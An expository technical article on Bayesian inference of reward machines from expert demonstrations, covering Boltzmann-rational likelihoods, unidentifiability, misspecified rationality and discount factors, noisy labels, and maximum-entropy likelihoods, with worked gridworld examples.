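# Posterior inference over reward machines from expert demonstrations

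## Reward machines, demonstrations and the posterior

A reward machine is a small finite automaton that rewards an agent according to the order in which events happen, so it can express tasks that depend on history, such as "fetch coffee, then bring it to the office". Posterior inference over reward machines uses an expert's demonstrations of such a task, in which the rewards are not observed, to assign a probability to each machine the expert might be following. It is a branch of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers an agent's reward from its behaviour.

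The coffee task comes from OfficeWorld, a toy building that researchers use as a test bed. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a grid of 12 by 9 cells in which an agent moves one cell at a time. In the paper's example, the agent starts at cell (4,6), steps left to the coffee maker at (3,6), steps back to (4,6), and then walks down twice to the office at (4,4), where it earns a reward of 1. If the agent had walked straight down from (4,6) without getting coffee, it would have reached the same office by the same last move but earned no reward.

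A reward that depends only on the current position cannot express this. If the office cell gives a reward of 1, an agent that arrives without coffee also receives it, and adding a reward at the coffee maker does not change that. The expert's moves show the same problem. The agent visits (4,6) twice, and the best move is left the first time and down the second. If reward depended only on position, each move from (4,6) would have the same value on both visits, so both moves could be best only if they tied. A reward that depends on past states is called non-Markovian.

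### The coffee machine

The standard model of an agent's world is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks later rewards. The next state depends only on the current state and action. An ordinary MDP also has a reward function, which likewise doesn't depend on earlier history. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from an MDP without a reward function.

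Between the MDP and the reward machine sits a labelling function $L : S \to \Sigma$, which maps each state to an event label from a finite alphabet $\Sigma$. Here the labels are "coffee", "office" and "none". A reward machine is then a tuple $R = (U, u_0, \Sigma, \delta_u, \delta_r)$:

- $U$ is a finite set of nodes and $u_0$ is the initial node;
- $\delta_u : U \times \Sigma \to U$ is the transition function, which gives the next node;
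- $\delta_r : U \times \Sigma \to \mathbb{R}$ is the reward function, which gives the payment on that transition.

We call the machine's states "nodes" to distinguish them from the states of the world. Three nodes are enough for the coffee task. Each cell of the table gives the next node and the reward.

| Node | none | coffee | office |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (no coffee yet) | $u_0$, 0 | $u_1$, 0 | $u_0$, 0 |
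| $u_1$ (carrying coffee) | $u_1$, 0 | $u_1$, 0 | $u_2$, 1 |
| $u_2$ (delivered) | $u_2$, 0 | $u_2$, 0 | $u_2$, 0 |

From here on "the coffee machine" means this table, and the appliance in the building is the coffee maker. The successful walk produces the label sequence none, coffee, none, none, office, and the table turns it into nodes and rewards:

| Cell | Label | Node before | Node after | Reward |
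|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,6) | none | $u_0$ | $u_0$ | 0 |
| (3,6) | coffee | $u_0$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| (4,6) | none | $u_1$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| (4,5) | none | $u_1$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| (4,4) | office | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | 1 |

The direct walk produces none, none, office. The machine never leaves $u_0$ and pays nothing.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to help agents learn, not for inference. They argued that somebody has to program an artificial agent's reward anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. An agent that knows coffee delivery has two stages can learn a separate policy for each. Their version of the task adds decorations that the agent must not break, and their machines can read several events at once, which is equivalent to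 using a larger alphabet with one label per combination.

A reward machine with one node can express any Markovian reward, and machines with more nodes can express any reward that sorts histories by a finite set of regular expressions (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020, *Reward Machines*). They cannot express a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as how many times the agent has ever visited a cell, because a finite set of nodes cannot store the count.

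The nodes also make the problem Markovian again. The product MDP has as its states the pairs $(s, u)$ of a world state and a node, and its transitions are

$$T'\big((s',u') \mid (s,u), a\big) = \begin{cases} T(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with reward $\delta_r(u, L(s'))$. The world moves as before and the node follows along. OfficeWorld with the coffee machine has 108 × 3 = 324 such pairs, and in 3 of them the agent stands on (4,6). In the pair with $u_0$ the best move is left, in the pair with $u_1$ it is down, and the contradiction from the opening example is gone. Any standard planning algorithm can now solve the task.

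### What a demonstration leaves out

Most methods for learning a reward machine use observed rewards. In *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues have an agent explore its environment and record traces of observations, actions and rewards, then search for a machine that fits the traces. Two recorded walks that end at the office, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, are enough to prove that the task depends on history. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) lists earlier methods that instead observe the machine's node directly, and others that query an oracle about which label sequences count.

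A demonstration records only where the expert went and what they did there. It usually contains no failures, since an expert delivering coffee has no reason to walk to the office without it. The only evidence that the task requires memory is that the expert acts differently in the same cell after different histories.

Expert demonstrations never single out one reward, a problem known from the start of the field. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell called it degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal. The extreme case is the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because every policy collects zero. Amin and Singh note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that no single experiment can rule out this reward.

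More plausible alternatives can also fit the demonstrations. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir describe a four-state world where the expert keeps cycling through the same states. A high reward at any one of three states would explain this behavior. Reward machines add ambiguity about structure. For example, the reward machine for the coffee task could be modified so that delivery leads back to $u_0$, which lets the agent earn the reward again. If every recording stops at the first delivery, the same moves are optimal under both machines, so even a flawless expert's demonstrations cannot distinguish them.

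### Bayes' rule for machines

Ramachandran and Amir's response was to stop looking for one reward and keep a probability distribution. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, carried the idea over to reward machines. For a machine $R$ and demonstrations $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\, P(R).$$

The prior $P(R)$ is the learner's belief about reward machines before seeing the demonstrations, typically that simple ones are more likely. The likelihood $P(D \mid R)$ is the probability that an expert following $R$ would have acted as the demonstrations show. The normalizing constant is the same for every machine, so it cancels when the learner compares two of them, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio measures the evidence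 in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

The likelihood needs a model of the expert. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational expert, who picks better actions more often but not always:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q(s,a',R)}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a,R)$ is the total discounted reward the expert can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The rationality coefficient $\alpha$ states how reliably the expert prefers better actions, from random choice at zero to perfect choice at infinity. (Some methods for pass-or-fail tasks derive a related likelihood from the principle of maximum causal entropy.)

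This model already weakens the case for the all-zero reward. If every $Q$ is zero, the formula gives each of four moves probability 1/4, so the four-move coffee walk has likelihood 1/256. Repeated demonstrations of the same purposeful behavior soon make the all-zero reward a very poor explanation. Topper and colleagues go further and declare the all-zero machine invalid.

As written, though, the formula does not fit the coffee expert. Ramachandran and Amir assume a stationary policy, one in which the choice of action depends on the current state and nothing earlier. The coffee expert violates this at (4,6). In the product MDP the assumption holds again, because the node carries the relevant part of the past. So Topper and colleagues store each step of a demonstration as a triple $(s_i, \lambda_i, a_i)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the sequence of labels up to that point, and compute

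$$P(D \mid R) \propto \prod_i \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s_i, \lambda_i, a_i, R)}}{\sum_{a} e^{\alpha Q(s_i, \lambda_i, a, R)}}.$$

To evaluate one factor, the learner feeds $\lambda_i$ through the candidate machine, finds the node it ends in, and looks up the $Q$-value for that state and node. The environment's transition probabilities are the same under every candidate, so they cancel.

The node is not part of the data. Each candidate has its own nodes, and its own transition function maps the same history to one of them. For example, an "office-only" machine gives a reward of 1 at the first visit to the office, with or without coffee. When the expert is on (4,6) for the second time, the coffee machine is in $u_1$, while the office-only machine is still in its initial node.

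Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 10$, and assume open floor around the starting cell. Under the coffee machine, the shortest successful walk takes four moves and begins with left. Its reward arrives on the fourth move, so $Q = 0.9^3 = 0.729$. Any other first move adds two steps, so $Q = 0.9^5 \approx 0.590$. The Boltzmann formula then gives left a probability of 0.57. Under the office-only machine, the best first move is down, with $Q = 0.9$. The other three have $Q = 0.729$, and left has a probability of only 0.12. Once the expert has the coffee, the remaining task under both machines is to reach the office, so each of the last three moves has the same probability under either machine. The first move therefore accounts for the whole change in the odds, a factor of about 4.9 (1.6 nats) in favour of the coffee machine.

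No amount of such data can fully identify the rewards, because different rewards can give the same likelihood. Doubling every reward while halving $\alpha$ leaves the likelihood unchanged, so $\alpha$ is meaningful only once the scale of the rewards is fixed. Topper and colleagues fix it by taking the set of possible reward values as known. Adding the same constant to every reward at every step also leaves the likelihood unchanged, because it raises all the $Q$-values in a state equally and the increase cancels. More generally, if two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy, no learner that relies on such policies can distinguish them (Skalse and Abate, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The corresponding notion for reward machines is policy equivalence, which means that two machines lead to the same optimal behaviour in a given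 world.

### What may be unknown, and what counts as an answer

So far we have assumed that the labels are given and the whole table is unknown. Published methods differ a good deal in what they take as given. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) separates the unknowns into the transition function, the labelling function and the reward function. The difficulty of the inference depends largely on which of these the learner has to find.

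If only the reward values are missing, the learner knows which node each history leads to, and the task reduces to ordinary IRL on the product MDP. The problem is much larger if the transition structure is also unknown. A machine with $n$ nodes, $m$ labels and $G$ possible reward values has $nm$ table entries, each with $nG$ options, so there are $(nG)^{nm}$ possible tables. For the coffee task, with rewards of 0 or 1, that is $6^9$, or about ten million, although many of these are the same machine with its nodes renumbered. If the labelling function is missing as well, the demonstration is just a list of cells, and nothing distinguishes (3,6) from the others. There are $3^{108}$ ways to put three labels on the grid. Most methods for learning reward machines assume a perfect detector of events, as Parac and colleagues point out, and so avoid this case.

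Methods also differ in what they return. A full posterior gives every candidate its probability, while a MAP estimate is the single candidate with the highest posterior probability. For ordinary rewards, Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean. They prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward has the lowest expected loss, and they warn that a MAP estimate poorly represents a distribution with several peaks. Topper and colleagues choose the MAP estimate because it is "not clear what it would mean to average" reward machines.

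They are right that averaging the tables makes no sense, since the numbering of nodes is arbitrary and no node lies halfway between $u_1$ and $u_2$. But averaging the rewards does make sense. A learner can run two machines side by side on the same labels and output the weighted mean of their rewards. The result is itself a reward machine, whose nodes are pairs of nodes from the original two. Ramachandran and Amir's proof needs only that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, which remains true here. However, combining $K$ machines of $n$ nodes each can take $n^K$ nodes, so the objection still holds in practice for more than a handful of candidates.

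A MAP estimate also picks one candidate without showing whether another fits the data equally well. In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel (2026) study a wider class of models, in which the environment's dynamics may also depend on history. They prove that if two candidates give equal likelihood to everything the observed policy can generate, their posterior odds stay at the prior odds however much data arrives. The proof is a one-line cancellation that applies equally to reward machines.

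This matters most when the learner has to act on the inferred task, because rewards that explain the same demonstrations can require different behaviour in a new setting, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) stresses. A robot that has settled on the repeating reward machine will go back for a second cup of coffee after the first delivery, but one that still gives the single-delivery machine half the probability has a reason to stop and ask.

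## A small example: how expert noise and missing labels widen the posterior

How long several machines stay plausible depends on how reliably the expert acts and how much the learner knows about the labels. The constructed example below shows both effects with two machines and a single choice, using numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

An agent stands at a junction. A corridor of ten steps leads from there to a spot B. A one-way loop of 20 steps also leaves the junction, passes a spot A and returns to the junction. The expert is following one of two machines:

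- $H_1$ pays 1 for reaching B at any time;
- $H_2$ pays 1 for reaching B, but only after A.

Both machines subtract 0.01 per step, without discounting. The expert either goes directly to B or makes a detour via A. Under $H_1$ the direct route takes 10 steps and is worth 0.9, while the detour takes 30 and is worth 0.7. Under $H_2$ the detour is still worth 0.7, but an expert who goes directly to B gets no reward on arrival and has to walk back, take the loop and return to B, which takes 50 steps in total and is worth 0.5. The gap between the better and worse routes is therefore $g = 0.2$ under either machine. Each recording stops at the first arrival at B, so the learner sees one choice per demonstration and never sees the expert turn back.

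$H_1$ is the simpler machine, so let the prior odds be 20 to 1 in its favour. If $H_2$ is true, the demonstrations must provide $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats of evidence for it before the odds are even.

### What one detour is worth

For a Boltzmann-rational expert, the probability of a detour under $H_2$ is

$$\frac{e^{0.7\alpha}}{e^{0.7\alpha} + e^{0.5\alpha}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g\alpha}}.$$

Under $H_1$ the detour is the worse route by the same gap, so its probability is $1/(1 + e^{g\alpha})$. The ratio of the two is $e^{g\alpha}$. Each detour thus adds $g\alpha$ nats for $H_2$, and each direct trip takes the same amount away. If $H_2$ is true, the expected gain per demonstration is

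$$g\alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-g\alpha}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{g\alpha}}\right) = g\alpha \tanh\frac{g\alpha}{2}.$$

Dividing 3.0 nats by this gain shows how many demonstrations it takes, on average, to reach even odds:

| α | Detours if $H_2$ is true | Nats per detour | Expected nats per demonstration | Demonstrations to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.995% | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 73% | 1 | 0.46 | 7 |
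| 1 | 55% | 0.2 | 0.020 | 150 |

When $g\alpha$ is small, $\tanh(g\alpha/2)$ is close to $g\alpha/2$, and the expected gain is about $(g\alpha)^2/2$. The number of demonstrations needed is then about $150/\alpha^2$, so halving $\alpha$ quadruples it. The dependence is quadratic because a less careful expert makes detours less consistently, and each detour is also weaker evidence.

These are averages, and individual learners vary a lot. At α = 1, the expected odds after 300 demonstrations have shifted to 20 to 1 for $H_2$, but the standard deviation of the log odds is 3.4 nats, so about one learner in five would still favour $H_1$.

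More data eventually settles a question like this one. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty due to having few demonstrations from ambiguity that no number of demonstrations removes. Uncertainty from expert noise is of the first kind, as long as the learner has the right model of the noise.

### Assuming the wrong α

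Suppose $H_2$ is true and the expert has α = 1, but the learner assumes α = 50. The expert takes the direct route 45% of the time. The learner treats each direct trip as 10 nats of evidence for $H_1$, so a single trip raises the odds in favor of $H_1$, the wrong machine, from 20:1 to about 440,000:1. With the correct α, the same trip would have raised them to 24:1.

Further demonstrations correct this only slowly. After 11 of them, direct trips still outnumber detours in 37% of cases, and after 101, in 16%. In all those cases, the learner's odds favor the wrong machine by at least 440,000 to 1.

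The opposite mistake, assuming α = 1 when the expert has α = 50, is milder. The learner credits each detour with 0.2 nats and needs 15 detours instead of one to reach even odds. This wastes data, but almost nothing leads the learner to the wrong conclusion.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves why overestimating the rationality coefficient does much more harm than underestimating it. When a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed coefficient rises. (In the example, the probability of a direct trip under $H_2$ is at most $e^{-0.2\alpha}$.) When the person chooses optimally, the true reward remains a maximum-likelihood answer whatever coefficient the learner assumes. In the paper's simulated gridworlds, a learner with a default coefficient of 1 did much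 worse than one with the true value when the feedback was very noisy, while underestimating the coefficient did little harm. A learner that first estimated the coefficient from a few choices the person made under known rewards did about as well as one that knew it.

Bajgar and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. They generated gridworld demonstrations at four levels of rationality, from random to optimal, and trained their learner on each set, assuming each of the four levels in turn. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a less rational expert than the real one. Overall, slightly underestimating the expert's rationality was safer than overestimating it.

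For reward machines, though, these results understate the harm of guessing a low α. Ghosal and colleagues defend low coefficients under a uniform prior, whereas a learner of reward machines usually starts with a strong preference for simple ones. With a low α, the learner needs more demonstrations to overcome that preference. In the example, the learner who guesses low still favours $H_1$ after 14 consecutive detours by a nearly flawless expert.

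### What a wrong model does with unlimited data

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors remain even with unlimited data. In their framework, the learner is given the expert's exact policy and picks a reward that would produce it under the learner's model of the expert. They proved that a learner using the Boltzmann model with the wrong α picks a reward that ranks all policies correctly. For example, a learner that assumes α = 50 when the true value is 1 infers a reward fifty times too small, but scaling the reward doesn't change the ranking. If the model is wrong in any other way, a correct ranking is not guaranteed.

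They also proved a weaker guarantee, that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies, for any expert who takes every action with some probability and the best actions most often, whatever the exact formula for those probabilities. A learner who assumes the expert is perfectly optimal has no such guarantee if the expert makes any error.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same rescaling to bound how suboptimal the expert appears when the learner assumes the wrong coefficient. If the expert's real coefficient is $\alpha_E$ and the learner assumes $\alpha$, the bound is proportional to $(\alpha_E/\alpha - 1)^2$, a factor of only 0.01 for a 10% error.

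However, the rescaling argument needs a candidate with rescaled rewards, which a learner who fixed the reward values in advance may not have. Both machines in the example give a reward of 1, so with α wrongly set to 50, neither predicts the real behaviour. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) applies a classical result to this situation, in which a learner naively trusts an imperfect expert. The posterior concentrates on the candidates closest to the real behaviour in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood, in nats, that a candidate loses per observation compared with the truth.

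For the α = 1 expert, $H_2$ loses 3.8 nats per demonstration and $H_1$ loses 4.8, so a learner with only these two candidates settles on $H_2$. If the all-zero machine is also a candidate, it loses only 0.005 nats, because it predicts an even split between the routes and the real split is 55 to 45. The learner then becomes certain that the expert wants nothing, and more data strengthens this mistake. Topper and colleagues exclude the all-zero machine, but the posterior would concentrate in the same way on any other machine that makes the two routes almost equally good.

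Errors in the discount factor can be worse than errors in α. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that the standard models guarantee the right optimal policies only if the learner has exactly the right discount factor and transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) then showed that even small errors can do substantial damage in the worst case, contrary to what they had expected in 2022. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. However small the error in the discount factor, they could not guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which two rewards are nearly unrelated.

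A small error in the assumed discount factor can change which route the learner expects the expert to take. Consider a variant of the example without step costs, in which the true machine gives a reward of 1 for B alone and 2 for B after A. At a discount factor of 0.97, the detour is worth $2 \times 0.97^{30} \approx 0.80$ and the direct route $0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$, so the expert takes the detour. At 0.96, the values are 0.59 and 0.66. Under the true machine, a learner who assumes 0.96 therefore expects this expert to take the direct route and treats every detour as a mistake.

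Skalse and Abate's negative results concern the worst pair of all possible rewards, and a short list of candidates may not contain such a pair. Between $H_1$ and $H_2$, for instance, a wrong discount factor changes the size of the evidence but never its sign, because the direct route is best under $H_1$ and the detour under $H_2$ at any discount factor. Restricting the candidates therefore makes a learner of reward machines somewhat more robust, provided the true machine is among them.

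### Averaging over an unknown α

A learner who doesn't know α can give it a prior and average the likelihood over it:

$$P(D \mid H) = \sum_\alpha P(\alpha)\, P(D \mid H, \alpha).$$

Let α be 1 or 50 with equal probability, and suppose the expert makes a detour in three demonstrations out of four. If the learner fixes α at 50, the four demonstrations together give 20 nats of evidence for $H_2$. If it averages over α instead, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.5, or 0.4 nats. Under $H_2$ the four choices have probability 0.075 if α = 1 but only 0.000045 if α = 50, because such a reliable expert would almost never go direct. Under $H_1$ the probabilities are 0.050 and practically zero. The one direct trip is therefore enough to shift almost all the posterior weight to α = 1, which describes a careless expert whose detours are only weak evidence for $H_2$.

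Four detours out of four would give 3.3 nats, whereas a fixed α of 50 would give 40. The learner cannot be more certain because, under $H_1$, a careless expert would still take each detour with probability 0.45, so each additional detour adds about 0.8 nats.

The strength of the evidence also depends on whether all the demonstrations come from one expert. If a different person makes each one, with α drawn independently for each person from the same two values, a single direct trip gives no information about how reliable the other demonstrators are. Three detours in four trips then provide 2.5 nats of evidence. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) handles such data by recording who made each demonstration and giving each demonstrator their own unknown expertise level.

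Without a further constraint, a learner cannot infer both α and the reward, because the expert's behaviour depends only on their product. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) fixes the scale of the reward in competitive games and, under stated conditions, recovers both with an error that shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$ in the number of observations $N$. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) removes the same ambiguity by giving every reward unit length, in a harder setting where unlabelled trajectories come from agents who differ in both reward and randomness. It also distinguishes what infinitely long trajectories can identify from what trajectories of a fixed finite length can. Reward machines with known payments already have a fixed scale, so the obstacle for them is usually the amount of data.

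A single rationality coefficient per expert may still be too crude. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a separate coefficient for each feature of the task. After asking a demonstrator to attend to certain features, its learner sets high coefficients for those features and low ones for the rest. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts the coefficient for each comparison when learning from people's preferences.

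### Experts who plan differently

People also depart from the Boltzmann model in ways that no value of α describes. Suppose the expert in the example looks only 25 steps ahead. Under $H_2$ the reward arrives at step 30, so both routes look equally bad and the expert picks one at random. A learner who assumes full foresight gets no evidence on average in either direction, however long it watches. For a learner who knows about the short foresight, a single detour is strong evidence for $H_2$ unless α is very low, because under $H_1$ the expert would see the reward ten steps away and go straight to it.

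This matches a broader finding in *Human irrationality* (2021), which compared a learner that knew the type of irrationality with one that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational person. Across random MDPs and a driving task, the harm from the wrong model was far greater than the differences between types of irrationality.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models people as having limited foresight whose depth varies with the situation. It tests the model on recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Compared with a standard method, accuracy in predicting people's actions in held-out episodes rose from 0.549 to 0.647 on the road and from 0.629 to 0.718 on the highway. These gains suggest that full foresight is a poor assumption for people. The assumption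 is especially problematic in history-dependent tasks because their rewards often lie several stages ahead. Better prediction does not prove that the inferred reward is more accurate, however, since the model's extra flexibility alone could help.

A learner cannot infer the reward and an unrestricted planning process together. Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a single data set and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to determine both. Averaging over α works because α is the only unknown parameter in the planning process.

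### Bounds on suboptimality in place of α

Another approach limits how suboptimal the expert can be and rejects any task under which a demonstration would exceed that limit. In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) use this approach to learn task specifications written as formulas in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "do not visit B until you have visited A". They assume that every demonstration satisfies the true formula and costs at most $1 + \delta$ times the optimum, for a known δ. The learner rejects a candidate formula if it finds a trajectory that satisfies the formula and costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by $1 + \delta$.

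In the example, let cost be the number of steps. A detour takes 30 steps, so with δ = 0.7 no successful route can be shorter than $30/1.7 \approx 18$ steps. Under $H_1$ a ten-step route succeeds, so a single detour eliminates $H_1$. If δ is 2 or more, no number of detours can eliminate it. A recorded direct trip eliminates $H_2$, because under $H_2$ it would be a failed demonstration. The method tolerates inefficient demonstrations but not failed ones, so it suits a careful teacher better than the α = 1 expert.

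Chou and colleagues prove that stronger assumptions about the expert can shrink but never enlarge the set of formulas consistent with the demonstrations. If the only assumption is that the demonstrations succeed, even a formula that is always true is consistent with them. They also tested the method on a robot arm that had to press a button to fill a cup, grasp the cup and deliver it, keeping it at a safe angle after the grasp. From two suboptimal human demonstrations, with δ = 0.7, the method produced two formulas that were too permissive about the order of the steps before finding the correct one.

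*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) starts from several demonstrators, each with a declared level of suboptimality, and keeps the rewards consistent with all of them. When the experts are noisy, a small change in a declared level can change which machines are kept. In the example, the α = 1 expert loses 0.09 per trip on average if $H_2$ is true, and the same behaviour would lose 0.11 under $H_1$. A declared limit of 0.10 keeps only $H_2$, a limit of 0.12 keeps both machines, and a limit of 0.08 rejects both.

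### When the label for A is missing

So far the learner has known which spot is A. Suppose instead that the one-way loop passes two spots, X and Y, and either could be A. $H_2$ then splits into "X then B" and "Y then B". Anyone who enters the loop passes both spots, so the two machines give every route the same value. They are policy-equivalent, so the odds between them stay at the prior, even if the expert makes no mistakes and however many recordings the learner has.

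Only a new layout can distinguish "X then B" from "Y then B". Suppose X and Y are on separate loops of 20 steps. Under "X then B", starting with X's loop leads to a 30-step route worth 0.7, while starting with Y's loop leads to a 50-step route worth 0.5. Under "Y then B", the values swap. Each time the expert starts with X's loop, the learner gains $g\alpha$ nats of evidence for "X then B", so demonstrations in this layout can settle which hypothesis is correct.

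Chou and colleagues ran into the same problem with the order of events. Their simulated robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. On one floor plan, the most efficient way to visit all three already followed this order, and the learned formula did not require visiting the coffee machine before the goal. After they added a demonstration on another floor plan, where the robot had to double back for the coffee before heading to the goal, the learner recovered the full formula.

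In another task, this time without labels, a simulated quadrotor had to visit three regions around a building and avoid the building itself. After one demonstration, the learned formula required the quadrotor to visit the building and avoid one of the regions. With two or more demonstrations, the learner got this right. Extra demonstrations were enough here, without a new building, because they followed different paths. The three regions remained interchangeable, which is harmless because the task treats them alike.

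### When the learner misreads labels

Labels can also be present but unreliable. Suppose a junction has an exit on each side and a lamp that is green or red with equal probability. One machine rewards taking the left exit after green and the right exit after red, and a rival machine rewards the reverse. The expert sees the lamp correctly and never errs, but the learner's detector outputs the wrong colour with probability ε.

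If the detector reports green, the lamp really is green with probability $1 - \varepsilon$. An exit to the left then has probability $1 - \varepsilon$ under the first machine and ε under its rival. One decision can therefore supply at most

$$\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

nats, which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1. A noisy expert lowers the figure further. With the same gap of 0.2 between exits, a decision is worth 2.2 nats at α = 50, 0.78 at α = 5 and 0.16 at α = 1, compared with 10, 1 and 0.2 when the detector is perfect.

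The cap applies to each decision separately, so evidence still accumulates if the errors are independent. If a detector always misreads the same spot in the same way, repeated visits add no evidence. The formula also requires the two colours to be equally common. If the lamp is green only 10% of the time and ε = 0.1, half of all green reports are false, and a decision after a green report gives no evidence.

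A learner that ignores detector errors will attribute them to the expert. In this example, a flawless expert seen through a detector with ε = 0.1 looks exactly like an expert with α = 11 seen through a perfect detector, because both appear to choose wrongly one time in ten. Higher-stakes choices can separate the two explanations. If the gap between the exits rises from 0.2 to 0.4, an expert with α = 11 errs only about 1% of the time, while misread labels still produce apparent errors in 10% of decisions.

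## The recharging robot: maximum-entropy likelihoods for pass-or-fail tasks

In a pass-or-fail task, an episode passes if it meets every requirement and fails otherwise. The task can be specified as the set of histories that pass, which is equivalent to a non-Markovian reward of 1 for each history in the set and 0 for all others. Because the reward is binary, a learner can compute a likelihood from two success rates, the expert's and that of a robot moving at random, without planning separately for each candidate task.

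Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues developed this likelihood in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017), using a gridworld with coloured tiles. A robot moves north, south, east or west, and must reach a yellow recharge tile and never touch red lava. If it steps into blue water, it must step on a brown drying tile before it recharges. The drying rule depends on history, as the coffee task does.

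As a reward machine, the task needs five nodes. Four of them record whether the robot is wet and whether it has recharged, and the fifth records a failure:

| Node | water | drying tile | recharge tile | lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry, not recharged | wet, not recharged | no change | dry, recharged | failed |
| wet, not recharged | no change | dry, not recharged | failed | failed |
| dry, recharged | wet, recharged | no change | no change | failed |
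| wet, recharged | no change | dry, recharged | failed | failed |
| failed | no change | no change | no change | no change |

Plain tiles leave the machine in its current node. Episodes have a fixed length, and the machine gives a reward of 1 at the end if it is in either of the recharged nodes.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues preferred specifications because ordinary rewards were brittle. They took the water and drying tiles off the map and used standard IRL to fit a reward that depends only on the current tile. With a discount factor of 0.69, a robot maximising this reward recharged and stayed out of the lava. After they deleted one recharge tile, the best route under the same reward ran through the lava. A specification that forbids lava rules this out, because any history that touches lava fails. Specifications are also easier to combine, because a robot that satisfies "A and B" has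 to do both, whereas one that maximises the sum of two rewards can trade one off against the other.

### A likelihood from two success rates

Let $\varphi$ be a candidate task, with $\varphi(\xi) = 1$ if the history $\xi$ satisfies it and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be the expert's success rate at $\varphi$, and $q$ the success rate of a robot that picks every move at random. Many distributions over histories have the success rate $p$. The principle of maximum entropy selects the one that commits to as little as possible beyond that rate. With the world's transition probabilities as weights, it gives

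$$P(\xi \mid \varphi) = \frac{w(\xi)\, e^{\alpha \varphi(\xi)}}{Z},$$

where $w(\xi)$ is the product of the transition probabilities along $\xi$, $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and $\alpha$ is the rationality coefficient.

The exponential takes only two values, so the model multiplies the random robot's probability of every successful history by one factor and of every failed history by another. The successful histories have total probability $q$ for the random robot and $p$ for the expert. The factors are therefore $p/q$ for a success and $(1-p)/(1-q)$ for a failure. If $N$ of $m$ demonstrations satisfy the task, its log-likelihood relative to random behaviour is

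$$N \ln\frac{p}{q} + (m-N)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

and the learner can estimate $p$ as $N/m$.

Suppose the learner has six recordings in which the robot recharges without touching lava, but in one it recharges while still wet. A loose task requires only recharging and avoiding lava, and a strict task adds the drying rule. Suppose also that a robot acting at random satisfies the loose task 20% of the time and the strict one 5% (both figures are invented).

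| | Loose task | Strict task |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations that satisfy it | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Expert's rate $p$ | 1 | 0.83 |
| Random rate $q$ | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Nats per success | 1.61 | 2.81 |
| Nats per failure | – | −1.74 |
| Total | 9.7 | 12.3 |

The strict task leads by 2.7 nats, or odds of about 14 to 1, even though one demonstration fails it. Five successes at a task that a robot acting at random rarely completes outweigh one failure. The method of Chou and colleagues would have rejected the strict task because of that one failure.

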